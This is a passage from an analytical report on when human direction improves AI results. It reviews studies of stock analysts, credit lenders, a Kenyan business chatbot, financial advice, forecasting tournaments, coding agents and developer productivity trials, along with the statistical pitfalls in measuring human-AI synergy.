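| AI analyst's extreme errors that Man + Machine avoided | 32.2% | about 40% |

The first two rows count wins, so 50% would be a tie, and they don't show how much closer the winner was.

The AI analyst's lead is small, and part of it may come from how the researchers built the program. They write that they kept improving it until they were confident that it beat human analysts as a whole, and this approach tends to exaggerate how well a program would do on new forecasts. The 820,099 forecasts are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because share prices tend to rise and fall together. Human analysts beat the AI in 25.9% of the comparisons in 2001 and 51.8% in 2010. Analysts who had been in the more accurate half in each of the previous five years won 49.9% of their comparisons.

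Analysts don't always aim for accuracy either. Their median target was 8.0% too high, partly because brokerages like to please corporate clients with favourable forecasts. When Cao and colleagues corrected the predictable part of analysts' errors, the analysts' share of wins rose to 48.2% in the draft, which removed about 69% of the AI's lead. In the published version, the share rose to 46.5%, which removed only about 22% by the same calculation.

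"Man + Machine" beat both the analysts and the AI analyst, so it meets the numerical definition of synergy, but no person directed an AI. The analysts never saw the AI's forecasts, and the program set the weight given to theirs. *Discussion* (2026), a set of conference slides on AI in lending, also describes the AI as the final decision-maker in this study. The result shows that analysts' forecasts contained information the program lacked, much as physicians' plans contained items missing from GPT-5.4's advice. It doesn't show whether an analyst who saw the AI's forecast would have known when to follow it.

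Some of that information may be ordinary. The AI analyst used share prices from the end of the previous month and mostly quarterly company data, whereas analysts knew the price and news on the day of their forecast. The combined program also received the average forecast of the analysts who had covered the company in the past 90 days, so its gain doesn't come from one person's judgement alone. Still, analysts' forecasts added most for companies whose shares rarely trade, whose value lies in things like research, or who have heavy debts, and knowing a company well ought to matter in those cases.

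The closest Cao and colleagues come to studying analysts who use AI is a comparison over time. After satellite images of car parks and similar data became available for some companies, the analysts covering those companies improved relative to the AI analyst, mainly at brokerages that were hiring more AI staff. The researchers inferred AI use from job advertisements, so they did not observe how any analyst used it.

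### Lenders who could adjust an AI's recommendation

Costello, Down and Mehta (2020), in *Machine plus man*, tested what happens when people get more freedom to overrule an AI. They studied 428 companies that lend to their customers by selling goods on credit. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit for each. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders got a slider to raise or lower the limit and "incorporate your expertise and private information". The rest continued to see only the recommendation.

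Credit2B did not save the slider positions, so the researchers measured how far the amount outstanding differed from the recommended limit. In their 2019 draft, Costello and colleagues report that this gap averaged 62% and increased 18% more among lenders with the slider. Those lenders made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases. Their total lending did not detectably change, but they moved some of it from the safest customers to customers with lower scores.

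Their customers' late payments then fell by 13% more than in the control group, and fewer debts went to collection agencies. The draft calls the late payments "defaults", but it counts any payment that slips from current to 1–30 days late. Customers' average credit scores from another company, Experian, rose by 2 to 3 points more on a 100-point scale.

The improvement came mainly from private companies without social media accounts, possibly because lenders' own knowledge helps most when the model has little public information. The slider made no detectable difference to payment for public companies or for private companies with social media accounts.

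In the draft, the slider led to worse payment where several lenders competed for a customer. Lenders may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business, since orders rose by 68% more in the slider group. That figure is surprisingly large for lenders whose total credit barely changed, and it relies partly on customers' own projections. According to the published abstract, the effects were stronger in competitive markets, but "effects" could mean lower risk, higher orders or both.

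Sutherland (2020), in a published discussion of the experiment, questions whether the lenders were using private knowledge, because they changed their lending most for newer customers and should have known their long-standing customers better. Costello and colleagues reply in the draft that lenders investigate new customers carefully, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. Both points could be true, and the outcome data don't show which knowledge the lenders used.

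Lenders in the control group could also depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less and has no human-alone or AI-alone condition. The slider group also received an email, a banner and an invitation to a webinar, which may have made them pay more attention to credit decisions in general. The researchers followed payments for only two months.

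Full automation has done well in lending too. Morse (2024), in *AI Innovation for Credit*, cites Jansen, Nguyen and Shams's randomised experiment on car loans, in which loans underwritten by an algorithm had 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than those underwritten by people. The experiment compared AI alone with people alone, so it doesn't contradict the finding that lenders can improve on an AI's recommendation.

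*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, by Chen, Cheng and colleagues, studies a Chinese lender's loans to small businesses in Zhejiang province. The lender has used all three arrangements, but in different years. According to their slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man* (2026), people decided alone from 2016 to 2020, and the AI decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, loan officers have made the final decision with the AI's help. The pandemic and its aftermath affected these periods unevenly, so a difference in repayment between them could reflect the economy rather than how the lender made decisions.

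### Loans that nobody made

A lender sees repayments only on the loans it grants, which can make human judgement look better than it is. Suppose an AI approves 100 loans, of which 10 would default, and a loan officer then refuses 20 of them. If 5 of the refused borrowers would have defaulted, the default rate falls from 10% to 6.25% (5 out of 80), but the lender doesn't see that the other 15 would have repaid.

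Of the 20 borrowers the officer refused, 15 would have repaid. The refusals are profitable only if a bad loan loses more than three times what a good loan earns. The lender can't check this, because it never learns which of the refused borrowers would have repaid. To find out, it would have to grant some of those loans anyway, preferably at random.

The slider experiment suffers less from this problem, because it mostly measured changes in the size of loans rather than refusals. The researchers also reran their tests on loan amounts, counting customers who disappeared from the data as refusals, and got similar results. But some of those customers may not have ordered anything.

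### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial in Kenya in which weaker businesses tended to do worse with AI. The researchers randomly assigned 640 small-business owners to two groups. One group got an assistant that ran on GPT-4 and answered questions through WhatsApp. The other got a standard business guide, which almost none of them mentioned using. The assistant had standing instructions that described Kenyan small businesses and told it to offer three to five practical suggestions per question. Everyone with the assistant used the same system and could ask whatever they liked.

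The researchers had planned in advance to compare businesses that were above and below the median before the trial. They combined each owner's reported revenue and profit into one index, in standard deviations:

| | Effect of access to the assistant | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 (−0.06 to 0.16) | not clearly different from zero |
| Weaker half | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −8% |
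| Stronger half | +0.19 (−0.02 to 0.38) | +15% |

The gap of 0.27 between the two halves (0.06 to 0.48) is better established than the gain in the stronger half, which could be zero. In the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the gap is slightly over 0.20 and the weaker half's loss is nearly 10%.

In their later analysis, Otis and colleagues found no clear difference between the questions that weaker and stronger owners asked, although their February 2024 draft had concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder tasks. Weaker owners sent 18.6 messages on average and stronger owners 15.5, and both groups asked about similar topics. A program trained to tell the groups apart by their messages was right 49.2% of the time on owners it had not seen before, no better than guessing. It did equally badly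 with the assistant's replies.

Weaker and stronger owners used the advice differently. Among weaker owners without the assistant, 39% mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The share was 11.8 percentage points higher (0.9 to 22.8) among weaker owners with it. Stronger owners with the assistant more often described changes specific to their business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding another source of power during blackouts. The researchers therefore think stronger owners were better at picking suggestions that suited them.

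This explanation fits the data but doesn't fully account for the losses. If the extra discounts and advertising caused the whole 8% fall, the additional 11.8% of owners who mentioned them would have had to lose about two thirds of their revenue or profit. Other owners may have cut prices more deeply than they otherwise would have, which would make the explanation more plausible. The analysis of the messages was exploratory, and the researchers had already changed their explanation once.

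The trial randomised access to the assistant, but not who ran a strong business. Owners of stronger businesses may have had more cash, staff or customers, so they could carry out better ideas that weaker owners also recognised but couldn't act on. If judgement explains the difference, ChatBench's multiple-choice questions could not test that part of collaborative ability.

Experience with AI may also matter. Eighty per cent of the owners had never used generative AI, according to *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The assistant in the trial had only the information that the owner typed. The researchers suggest giving it more information about each business so that it can filter out unsuitable advice itself.

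### Personal details and financial advice

What people tell a chatbot about themselves can greatly change its investment advice. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) used data from households that were asked more than once how much financial risk they would take. Replacing one of a household's answers with another, and changing nothing else in the prompt, moved the recommended share of stocks by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model. For households whose answer had changed, the share moved by 24 to 35 points. Sending an identical prompt twice moved the share by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

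The wording around the answer mattered much less. For Mistral Large 4, the model that reacted most strongly, the average swing on a sample of 100 households was 18.2 points with the original prompt and 19.2 to 20.5 points with three alternative prompts.

An adviser should recommend fewer stocks to a cautious client, so a large change in advice isn't necessarily a mistake. But people don't always answer a question about risk the same way twice, and the models gave advice as if each answer were reliable. When households' answers differed by one level, their stock holdings differed by 10.4 percentage points, other things equal, while the models' advice changed by 1.9 to 2.7 times as much. However, many households rarely adjust their investments, so their holdings are a poor guide to what they should own.

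*AI Financial Advice* (2026) had a model write advice in words and then convert it into numbers. Repeating only the conversion produced about a quarter as much variation in the recommended share of stocks as repeating both steps, so most of the random variation came from the written advice. Someone who asks the same question twice may therefore get different reasoning as well as a different number.

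None of these measurements shows whether the advice made anyone richer. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) gave each participant an investor profile to play and had them discuss assets with an AI adviser and then rank the assets. Because the profile is assigned, researchers can check whether the ranking suits the client without waiting for market results, though people playing a role may be less careful than people investing their own savings. All the advisers ran on Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, and one part of the study varied their personality.

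### How much a few weeks of returns reveal

Live trading contests avoid some problems of research on past data, because nobody can adjust a strategy after seeing the result. But returns over a few weeks depend mostly on luck, so they are a poor way to rank AI models or the people using them.

Suppose that a trader is skilled enough to beat the market by 5 percentage points a year on average, and that the trader's lead over the market varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 points. The expected lead grows in proportion to time, while the typical effect of luck grows with its square root. Over T years,

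Expected lead = 5 × T

Typical luck = 20 × √T

After six weeks (T = 0.115), the expected lead is 0.6 points and the typical luck is 6.8. If results follow a bell curve, the trader has a 53% chance of being ahead of the market. The expected lead would take 64 years to reach twice the typical luck, a common rough standard for ruling out chance.

Picking the winner of a contest makes the problem worse. If 20 unskilled traders compete for six weeks and their luck is independent, the winner will beat the market by about 13 percentage points on average, equivalent to about 180% a year. If one of the 20 has the skill described above, that trader's chance of winning is only about 6%, compared with 5% for an entrant chosen at random.

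Taking more risk raises the chance of winning far more than this amount of skill does. An unskilled trader whose results vary twice as much as everyone else's, perhaps from borrowing to double every bet, would win nearly one contest in five. They would also come last just as often, but a headline about the winner wouldn't mention that. Dividing returns by their variability makes the comparison fairer, although a strategy that risks a rare, ruinous loss can look safe for weeks.

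Everyone who owns shares also tends to gain in a rising market, so an absolute return is even weaker evidence of skill than a lead over the market. If each entrant uses a different model as well as different instructions, even a very long contest can't separate the effects of the two. Forecasting tournaments with many unrelated questions give more independent results in the same time than one portfolio does.

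Researchers can get a longer record by testing strategies on past prices. Cao and colleagues simulated a portfolio that bought shares the AI analyst valued above the human analysts' targets and bet against those it valued below them. The portfolio gained between 0.75 and 1.66 percentage points a month, depending on how they adjusted for risk. The simulation compared the AI with human analysts and didn't test combining the two.

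Testing on past prices is a bigger problem with language models, because their training data may include what happened next. A model trained on text up to 2025 could "predict" which shares did well in 2023 by recalling the results from that text. A prompt that gives the company's name and the date might then beat one that leaves them out only because it helps the model recall the outcome. Cao and colleagues reduced this risk by retraining their program for each period on data from earlier years. People who use a commercial language model can't retrain it this way, so they have to test it on events after its training data ends, which often leaves only months of returns.

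## Does human direction matter less as models improve?

Better models probably need less direction on any given task. But people then give them longer and harder tasks, and it isn't clear that direction matters less on those.

On one view, models need human direction only temporarily. Teams of a human and a chess engine lost most of their lead over engines alone within a decade, reasoning models respond less to prompt-wording tricks, and people who work with a stronger AI usually do worse than the AI alone. If models keep improving, human corrections should eventually do more harm than good.

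The opposite view is that the person who sets the goal and checks the work should matter more as AI agents take on longer and more open-ended tasks, because a badly chosen goal or an early mistake can waste days of work.

### Corrections in short and long tasks

Suppose that a task consists of separate steps and that a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. An older model gets 95% of steps right and a newer one 99%, and a person who watches them catches half of their mistakes (the numbers are invented):

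| | Agent alone | With corrections | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, 10 steps | 60% | 78% | +18 |
| Newer model, 10 steps | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Newer model, 50 steps | 61% | 78% | +17 |

On the 10-step task, the person adds much less to the newer model's results. But if people now trust the newer model with 50-step tasks, they add almost as much as before. Both views fit these numbers because one is about a fixed task and the other is about the tasks people actually give the model.

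If the person also spoiled one correct step in every 200, they would still raise the older model's success rate on the 10-step task from 60% to 74%. With the newer model, they would introduce as many mistakes as they fixed. With a model that made fewer mistakes than the newer one, they would lower the success rate, usually by more on a longer task. Longer tasks therefore magnify the effect of human involvement, which helps only if people fix more mistakes than they introduce.

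The example ignores that real agents can detect their own mistakes. It also leaves out the choice of goal, and getting every step right doesn't help if the goal was wrong.

### Unaided completion rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

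| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, the agents were completing a larger share of the longer tasks than they had of the shorter ones in March, which is good evidence that they need less help than before. But they still failed to finish about two thirds of the longer tasks without help, and their success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

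These rates can't show whether direction came to matter more or less, because that would also require the success rates of the same agents on the same tasks with a person steering them. For example, suppose steering would have raised the March rate for the shorter tasks from 23% to 60%, a gain of 37 points. Direction came to matter more if steering would have raised the October rate from 46% to 90%, a gain of 44 points, but less if it would have raised it only to 65%, a gain of 19 points.

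"Unaided" also describes only what happens after a researcher has chosen the task and written the request, and a clearer request could raise the unaided rate. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' progress alone. If researchers learned which tasks agents do well, part of the rise would reflect better human direction.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as "central to AI development". The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. People in the same company evidently use agents very differently, but higher spending doesn't show that someone directs them better. The median researcher also said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

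In October 2026, about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to company figures reported in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This seems to favour the view that human direction still matters, but it measures how often people took part, not how much they improved the result. The 88% could include both a change where someone renamed a variable and one where someone rescued a failing design. To find the effect of people's involvement, the company would need to know how the same changes would have turned out without it.

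The two companies' figures can't be compared with each other either. OpenAI measured how many research tasks of a certain length its agents finish unaided (46%), and Google DeepMind measured how many code changes its agents finish unaided (12%), whether the changes are large or tiny. The difference therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are about four times as independent.

### Professional forecasters and bots

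Forecasting tournaments use questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so a model can't recall the outcome from its training data. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots in six tournaments since 2024. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both are the probabilities that the teams gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores:

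| Tournament | Bots' score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, they gave it about 0.3% less, and a gap that small could easily be luck (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

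The professionals may have used AI, so this may not be a comparison of humans alone with AI alone. Under a general competition rule, Metaculus lets people use AI tools if the final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding, and some of its professionals use language models. The rule doesn't show how many of the ten used AI in the summer tournament, or how. To the extent that they did, the result is closer to joint performance minus AI-alone performance, and people who could use AI had almost no advantage over bots working by themselves.

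In the spring tournament, the professionals also had three days per question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, so their score reflects teamwork as well as individual judgement.

The bots depend on people too, because somebody has to design the program that guides the model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) explains that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside such a program, called a "scaffold", which takes it through a long research process with prompts and tools. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best bots with elaborate scaffolds scored 5 to 11 more points per question than simple bots that ran the same model. Metaculus estimated that this advantage was equal to about nine months of progress in the models themselves.

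The builders' work may even have become more important. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which search the news and use a standard prompt. The best of them ranked first in early 2025, second of 96 the next quarter, 14th of 134 in the fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. But by then, nine of the ten best-placed builders who answered a survey used GPT-5.4, a newer model than the GPT-5.1 used by Metaculus's best simple bot. The gain of 5 to 11 points is also probably too high, because it comes from bots picked for having done well. In fall 2025, the time that builders reported spending had almost no correlation with their scores.

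A scaffold works without the person who built it, so a well-designed one raises the score AI gets on its own. This helps explain how people's knowledge can keep improving results while their involvement in each forecast becomes less useful.

Other comparisons suggest that AI has caught up. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on August 20, 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. He has worked with an AI forecasting company whose bots compete in such tournaments.

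Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI rather than choosing between them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in that answer, but the idea is reasonable. To test it, a contest between people and bots would need a third group in which forecasters direct the same bots on the same questions.

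### A software rewrite and a mathematical proof

Individual projects show more of what people contribute. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervised Anthropic's Claude as it moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the move took 11 days.

If the new version was about as long as the old one, Claude produced nearly 49,000 lines a day. An engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to check them all. The supervision must therefore have relied mostly on instructions, automated tests and selective checks.

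The project shows that one person with Claude could do this work. It doesn't show how much the person added, because nobody repeated the job with a novice in charge or with Claude alone. Sumner created Bun, so he knew what could go wrong far better than most engineers. Anthropic also owns Bun, which gives it a reason to publicise a success. And a rewrite has an unusually clear goal, since the old program shows what the new one should do. The project therefore provides little evidence about work in which choosing the goal is the hard part.

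*Mathematical research with GPT-5* (Diez, da Maia and Nourdin, 2025) describes what the three mathematicians contributed to a result they obtained with the model. They started from a known theorem that certain random quantities approach a bell curve, and asked GPT-5 to work out how quickly this happens. GPT-5 found a broadly correct approach but used a false formula that would have invalidated the proof. It corrected the formula after the mathematicians questioned it.

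The researchers next asked GPT-5 for a similar result about a different kind of randomness. GPT-5 overlooked a useful property that it could have deduced from the paper they had given it, and used it only after they pointed it out. They concluded that GPT-5 had mainly carried out their instructions.

The record lists each intervention, so it is better evidence than a general statement that a person supervised the work. But it can't show what would have happened without those interventions. A second attempt by GPT-5 might have avoided the false formula, or another model might have caught it. GPT-5 is also old, and de Neufville notes that AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics. When a proof is written for Lean, a program that checks every step, Lean can catch a false formula without a mathematician. Somebody still has to decide which theorem is worth proving and make sure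 that the formal statement means what it should.

Google DeepMind designed its AI Co-Mathematician around this division of work. The system does the literature searches, computations and proof attempts while a mathematician stays involved, according to Clauday's *DeepMind AI Co-Mathematician Hits 48% on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking as the new bottleneck in science, because agents can propose ideas faster than people can validate them. This supports the view that human checks will matter more, at least in fields without an equivalent of Lean. A biological hypothesis, for example, may take months of laboratory work to test.

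Published cases are also a biased sample, because people rarely write up projects in which an agent spent weeks getting nowhere. OpenAI calls its own case studies of scientists using GPT-5 "curated illustrations" and warns that the model can follow unproductive lines of reasoning if nobody corrects it. Published cases can leave out human mistakes too, such as an expert talking a model out of a good idea.

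### Experiments with and without steering

No published experiment appears to have tested the leading agents of 2026 on long tasks both with and without a person directing them, or to have randomly assigned experts and novices to direct the same agent on such tasks. Two experiments with much older models come closer.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents working with a person to agents working alone. When both delivered a result, users preferred the collaborative version 86% of the time for travel plans, 74% for analysing tables of data and 66% for reviewing related research. The advantage was largest for travel, where only the user knows what they would enjoy, so even a better model couldn't work it out alone. But these rates exclude cases in which an agent delivered nothing, and working with a person gives an agent more ways to get stuck.

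In *CowPilot* (2025), Huq, Wang and colleagues let people pause a web-browsing agent, reject its next step or take over. On tasks from five common websites, people and the agent together succeeded 95% of the time, with people carrying out 15.2% of the steps. A few well-timed corrections can evidently help a lot. However, most people can book a ticket or find a product by themselves, so they could easily recognise the agent's mistakes and finish the job if it failed. Someone supervising an agent on a proof or a large program may not be able to do either.

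In both experiments, steering helped weak agents, which both views predict. To tell the views apart, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with successive models, on fixed tasks and on the longer tasks people give each new model.

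## Which comparisons can show that human direction made the difference?

To show that human direction made the difference, a study has to vary who directs the model, or how, while keeping the model, tasks and resources the same. Most studies don't fully meet this standard. But their flaws often bias the result in a predictable way, so a reader can tell whether the reported effect is more likely to be too large or too small.

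### The AI-alone score

When a study doesn't test the AI alone, the person's contribution tends to seem larger than it is, because a gain that came from the model can look like the result of teamwork.

Researchers who add the AI-alone condition must decide who writes the model's prompt. Suppose the model alone scores 70% with a plain prompt and 78% after researchers have refined the prompt. If people working with the model score 75%, the synergy is +5 points against the plain prompt and −3 against the refined one. A poor prompt therefore favours the people in the study. The refined prompt is the better benchmark for an employer who could pay someone to write it.

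A comparison favours the model if the model gets better information, such as the complete written cases in many of the medical trials, or if it saw the test questions in training. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini largely on public datasets, and warns that the model may have seen some of the questions before. Memorised answers would raise the model's solo score without making it better at new tasks, so people would seem to add less than they do.

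*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared three conditions that started from the same information, including an algorithm's recommendation of how much stock to order. A person decided alone in one condition, and a language model decided alone in another. In the joint condition, the model saw the recommendation first and then advised the person, who made the decision. The joint score was 0.534, about 10% above the 0.484 of the better solo condition. The algorithm can't explain this lead, because its recommendation was available in all three conditions.

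### Time and computation

A person working with an AI often gets more time or computation than either gets alone, which makes the combination look better than it is. For example, doctors who see the AI's answer and then revise their own have looked at each case twice, and freestyle chess teams could use several computers.

Extra computation can also improve a model's accuracy. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If researchers ask it five times and take the majority answer, its accuracy rises to 68%, provided its mistakes are independent. A person and the model working together who scored 65% would do better than a single run but worse than the majority vote. Real models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gain from voting is usually smaller. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) uses votes over five answers for its AI-alone scores,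 which is a stricter test of human help than using a single answer.

### Users who take on harder tasks

When users choose their own tasks, good users can look worse than bad ones. Suppose that experts and novices use the same model, and the experts take on more of the hard tasks (the numbers are invented):

| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of tasks that are hard | Overall success |
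|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 90% | 60% | 80% | 66% |
| Novices | 80% | 40% | 20% | 72% |

The experts do better on both kinds of task, but the novices have the higher overall score. If half of everyone's tasks were hard, the experts would score 75% and the novices 60%. If the experts used the model only for easy tasks, the overall scores would instead exaggerate their advantage.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, found a similar pattern in records of real use. They sampled 26,958 English-language conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing them. The sample covers May 2023 to July 2025, with about 1,000 conversations a month. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how fluently the user worked with AI in each conversation and how complex the task was. Other models checked for signs of failure, such as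 a wrong answer or a request the chatbot never met.

In the most fluent group, 64% of conversations contained a sign of failure, compared with 24% in the least fluent group. But the most fluent users also had harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. When Potts and Sudhof adjusted for complexity, conversation length and the number of fluent behaviours, greater fluency was associated with more success.

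This supports the idea that harder tasks hid the benefit of fluency, but it doesn't show that fluent prompting caused the success. The ratings of fluency, complexity and failure all come from the same text. A user who objects to a mistake appears fluent and also leaves evidence of the mistake, whereas a user who believes a wrong answer may leave no sign of fluency or of the mistake. Potts and Sudhof classed 59% of the most fluent users' failures as visible, compared with 12% of the least fluent users'. If the models used to detect failures missed some of the less visible ones, the gap between 64% and 24% is too large.

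The chats also used different models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4.1-mini, and the mix of fluency levels changed over the same period. The adjustment doesn't account for which model a person had, so fluency could look more or less useful than it is.

The ratings also apply to conversations rather than people, so one person could get a high rating for a work project and a low one for a quick question. A copied prompt can also get a good rating. About 16% of the conversations in the sample used versions of a prompt for the image generator Midjourney that went viral in 2023, and the rating model gave 98% of them the second-highest level of fluency. Potts and Sudhof left these conversations out of their main analysis, but less popular copied prompts would be harder to spot.

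A larger study by the University of Texas at Austin and the accounting firm KPMG provides even less evidence about results. In *Generative AI and Accounting*, Hallman, Kowaleski and colleagues analysed 1.4 million prompts from 2,500 KPMG employees over eight months. They classed about 5% of the employees, or some 125 people, as highly sophisticated users, who wrote detailed first requests, gave the model examples, asked it to check itself and kept refining its answers.

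The university's announcement, *Behaviors Behind High‑Impact AI Use* from the McCombs School of Business, presents these employees as the most successful with AI. But neither account gives scores for the quality of their work or figures for the time they saved. The behaviours show that these employees used AI differently, but they could have done so without producing better reports than anyone else.

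Even if their reports were better, the prompts might not be the reason. Employees above manager level were overrepresented among the sophisticated users, and senior staff used AI for a wider range of professional problems. They probably also knew more about the work. Sophisticated users switched between models to suit the task, so the model varied too. KPMG uses the findings in its work for clients, so it has an interest in showing that companies can teach these habits. To test whether they can, it could train a random half of a group of employees, give everyone the same assignment and have the results graded by people who don't know who was trained.

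### Developers who don't want to work without AI

Random assignment prevents this kind of selection only if people accept the condition they get. Two trials by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, show how this can become harder as AI becomes more useful.

In the first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers listed real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the programmer could use AI. Each programmer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between programmers couldn't easily explain the result. The programmers defined the tasks before the random assignment, so nobody could make AI look productive by splitting a job into smaller pieces.

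In one trial, programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they were allowed to use AI (2% to 39% longer). Before the trial, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Users' own impressions are therefore poor evidence of how well they direct an AI.

The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the programmers made before the tasks were randomly assigned. The 19% figure adjusts for this.

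The trial measured the effect of access to AI, not the effect of good direction. The programmers could choose their tools and mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial had no AI-alone condition, so the slowdown could have come from weak models, poor direction or time spent checking the code. Programmers who had used Cursor before slowed down by a similar amount, which is some evidence that inexperience with the tool wasn't the cause, but the groups were very small.

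In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the ten programmers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of any speedup, because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI were often missing.

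Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose AI saves 50% of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 10% on the rest, for an average saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps half of the high-saving tasks out of the trial, the average in the trial falls to 23%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the true speedup.

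Some programmers also failed to finish tasks they had been randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the longest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was. Others ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Selection can also exaggerate a benefit, as it may have when Wu and colleagues compared physicians who had used AI with those who hadn't. METR's programmers could decline the trial because they liked AI too much, but where AI use is optional at work, the keenest and most capable employees may be the ones who use it.

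METR could avoid the problem of withheld tasks by assigning each programmer to work with or without AI throughout. But more programmers might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect. METR could also give everyone fixed tasks, although these would be less like the programmers' own work.

Surveys are much cheaper than trials. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value, possibly because they knew how wrong the programmers in the first trial had been.

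### Choosing the winner

Luck can affect which partner scores higher alone, and this makes synergy look worse than it is. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 75% of the time and each answer 100 independent questions. Each score has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so the higher of the two will be about 2.4 points above 75% on average. If the two together are also right 75% of the time, measured synergy will average about −2.4 points even though the true figure is zero.

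This bias shrinks to about 0.8 points with 1,000 questions each, and it almost disappears when one partner is clearly better. Researchers can also avoid it by using one set of questions to find the stronger partner and another to compare that partner with the pair.

Trying several ways of combining people and AI and reporting the best one overstates the benefit of combining them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* compares three rules for choosing between a person's answer and an AI's, and reports the best rule for each pairing. The scores come from a separate set of 3,163 test questions, but this prevents the bias only if researchers choose the rule before they see the test results.

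### How many answers are enough?

A study needs about 1,100 independent answers in each condition to tell a success rate of 75% from one of 80%. That number gives it 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference if the true difference is 5 points. The usual formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for significance and the 0.84 from the 80% power. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims, which raises the number to about 1,850.

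When 100 people each answer 11 questions, the 1,100 answers are not independent, because a good user will tend to do well on all 11. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs twice as many people as it would if the answers were independent.

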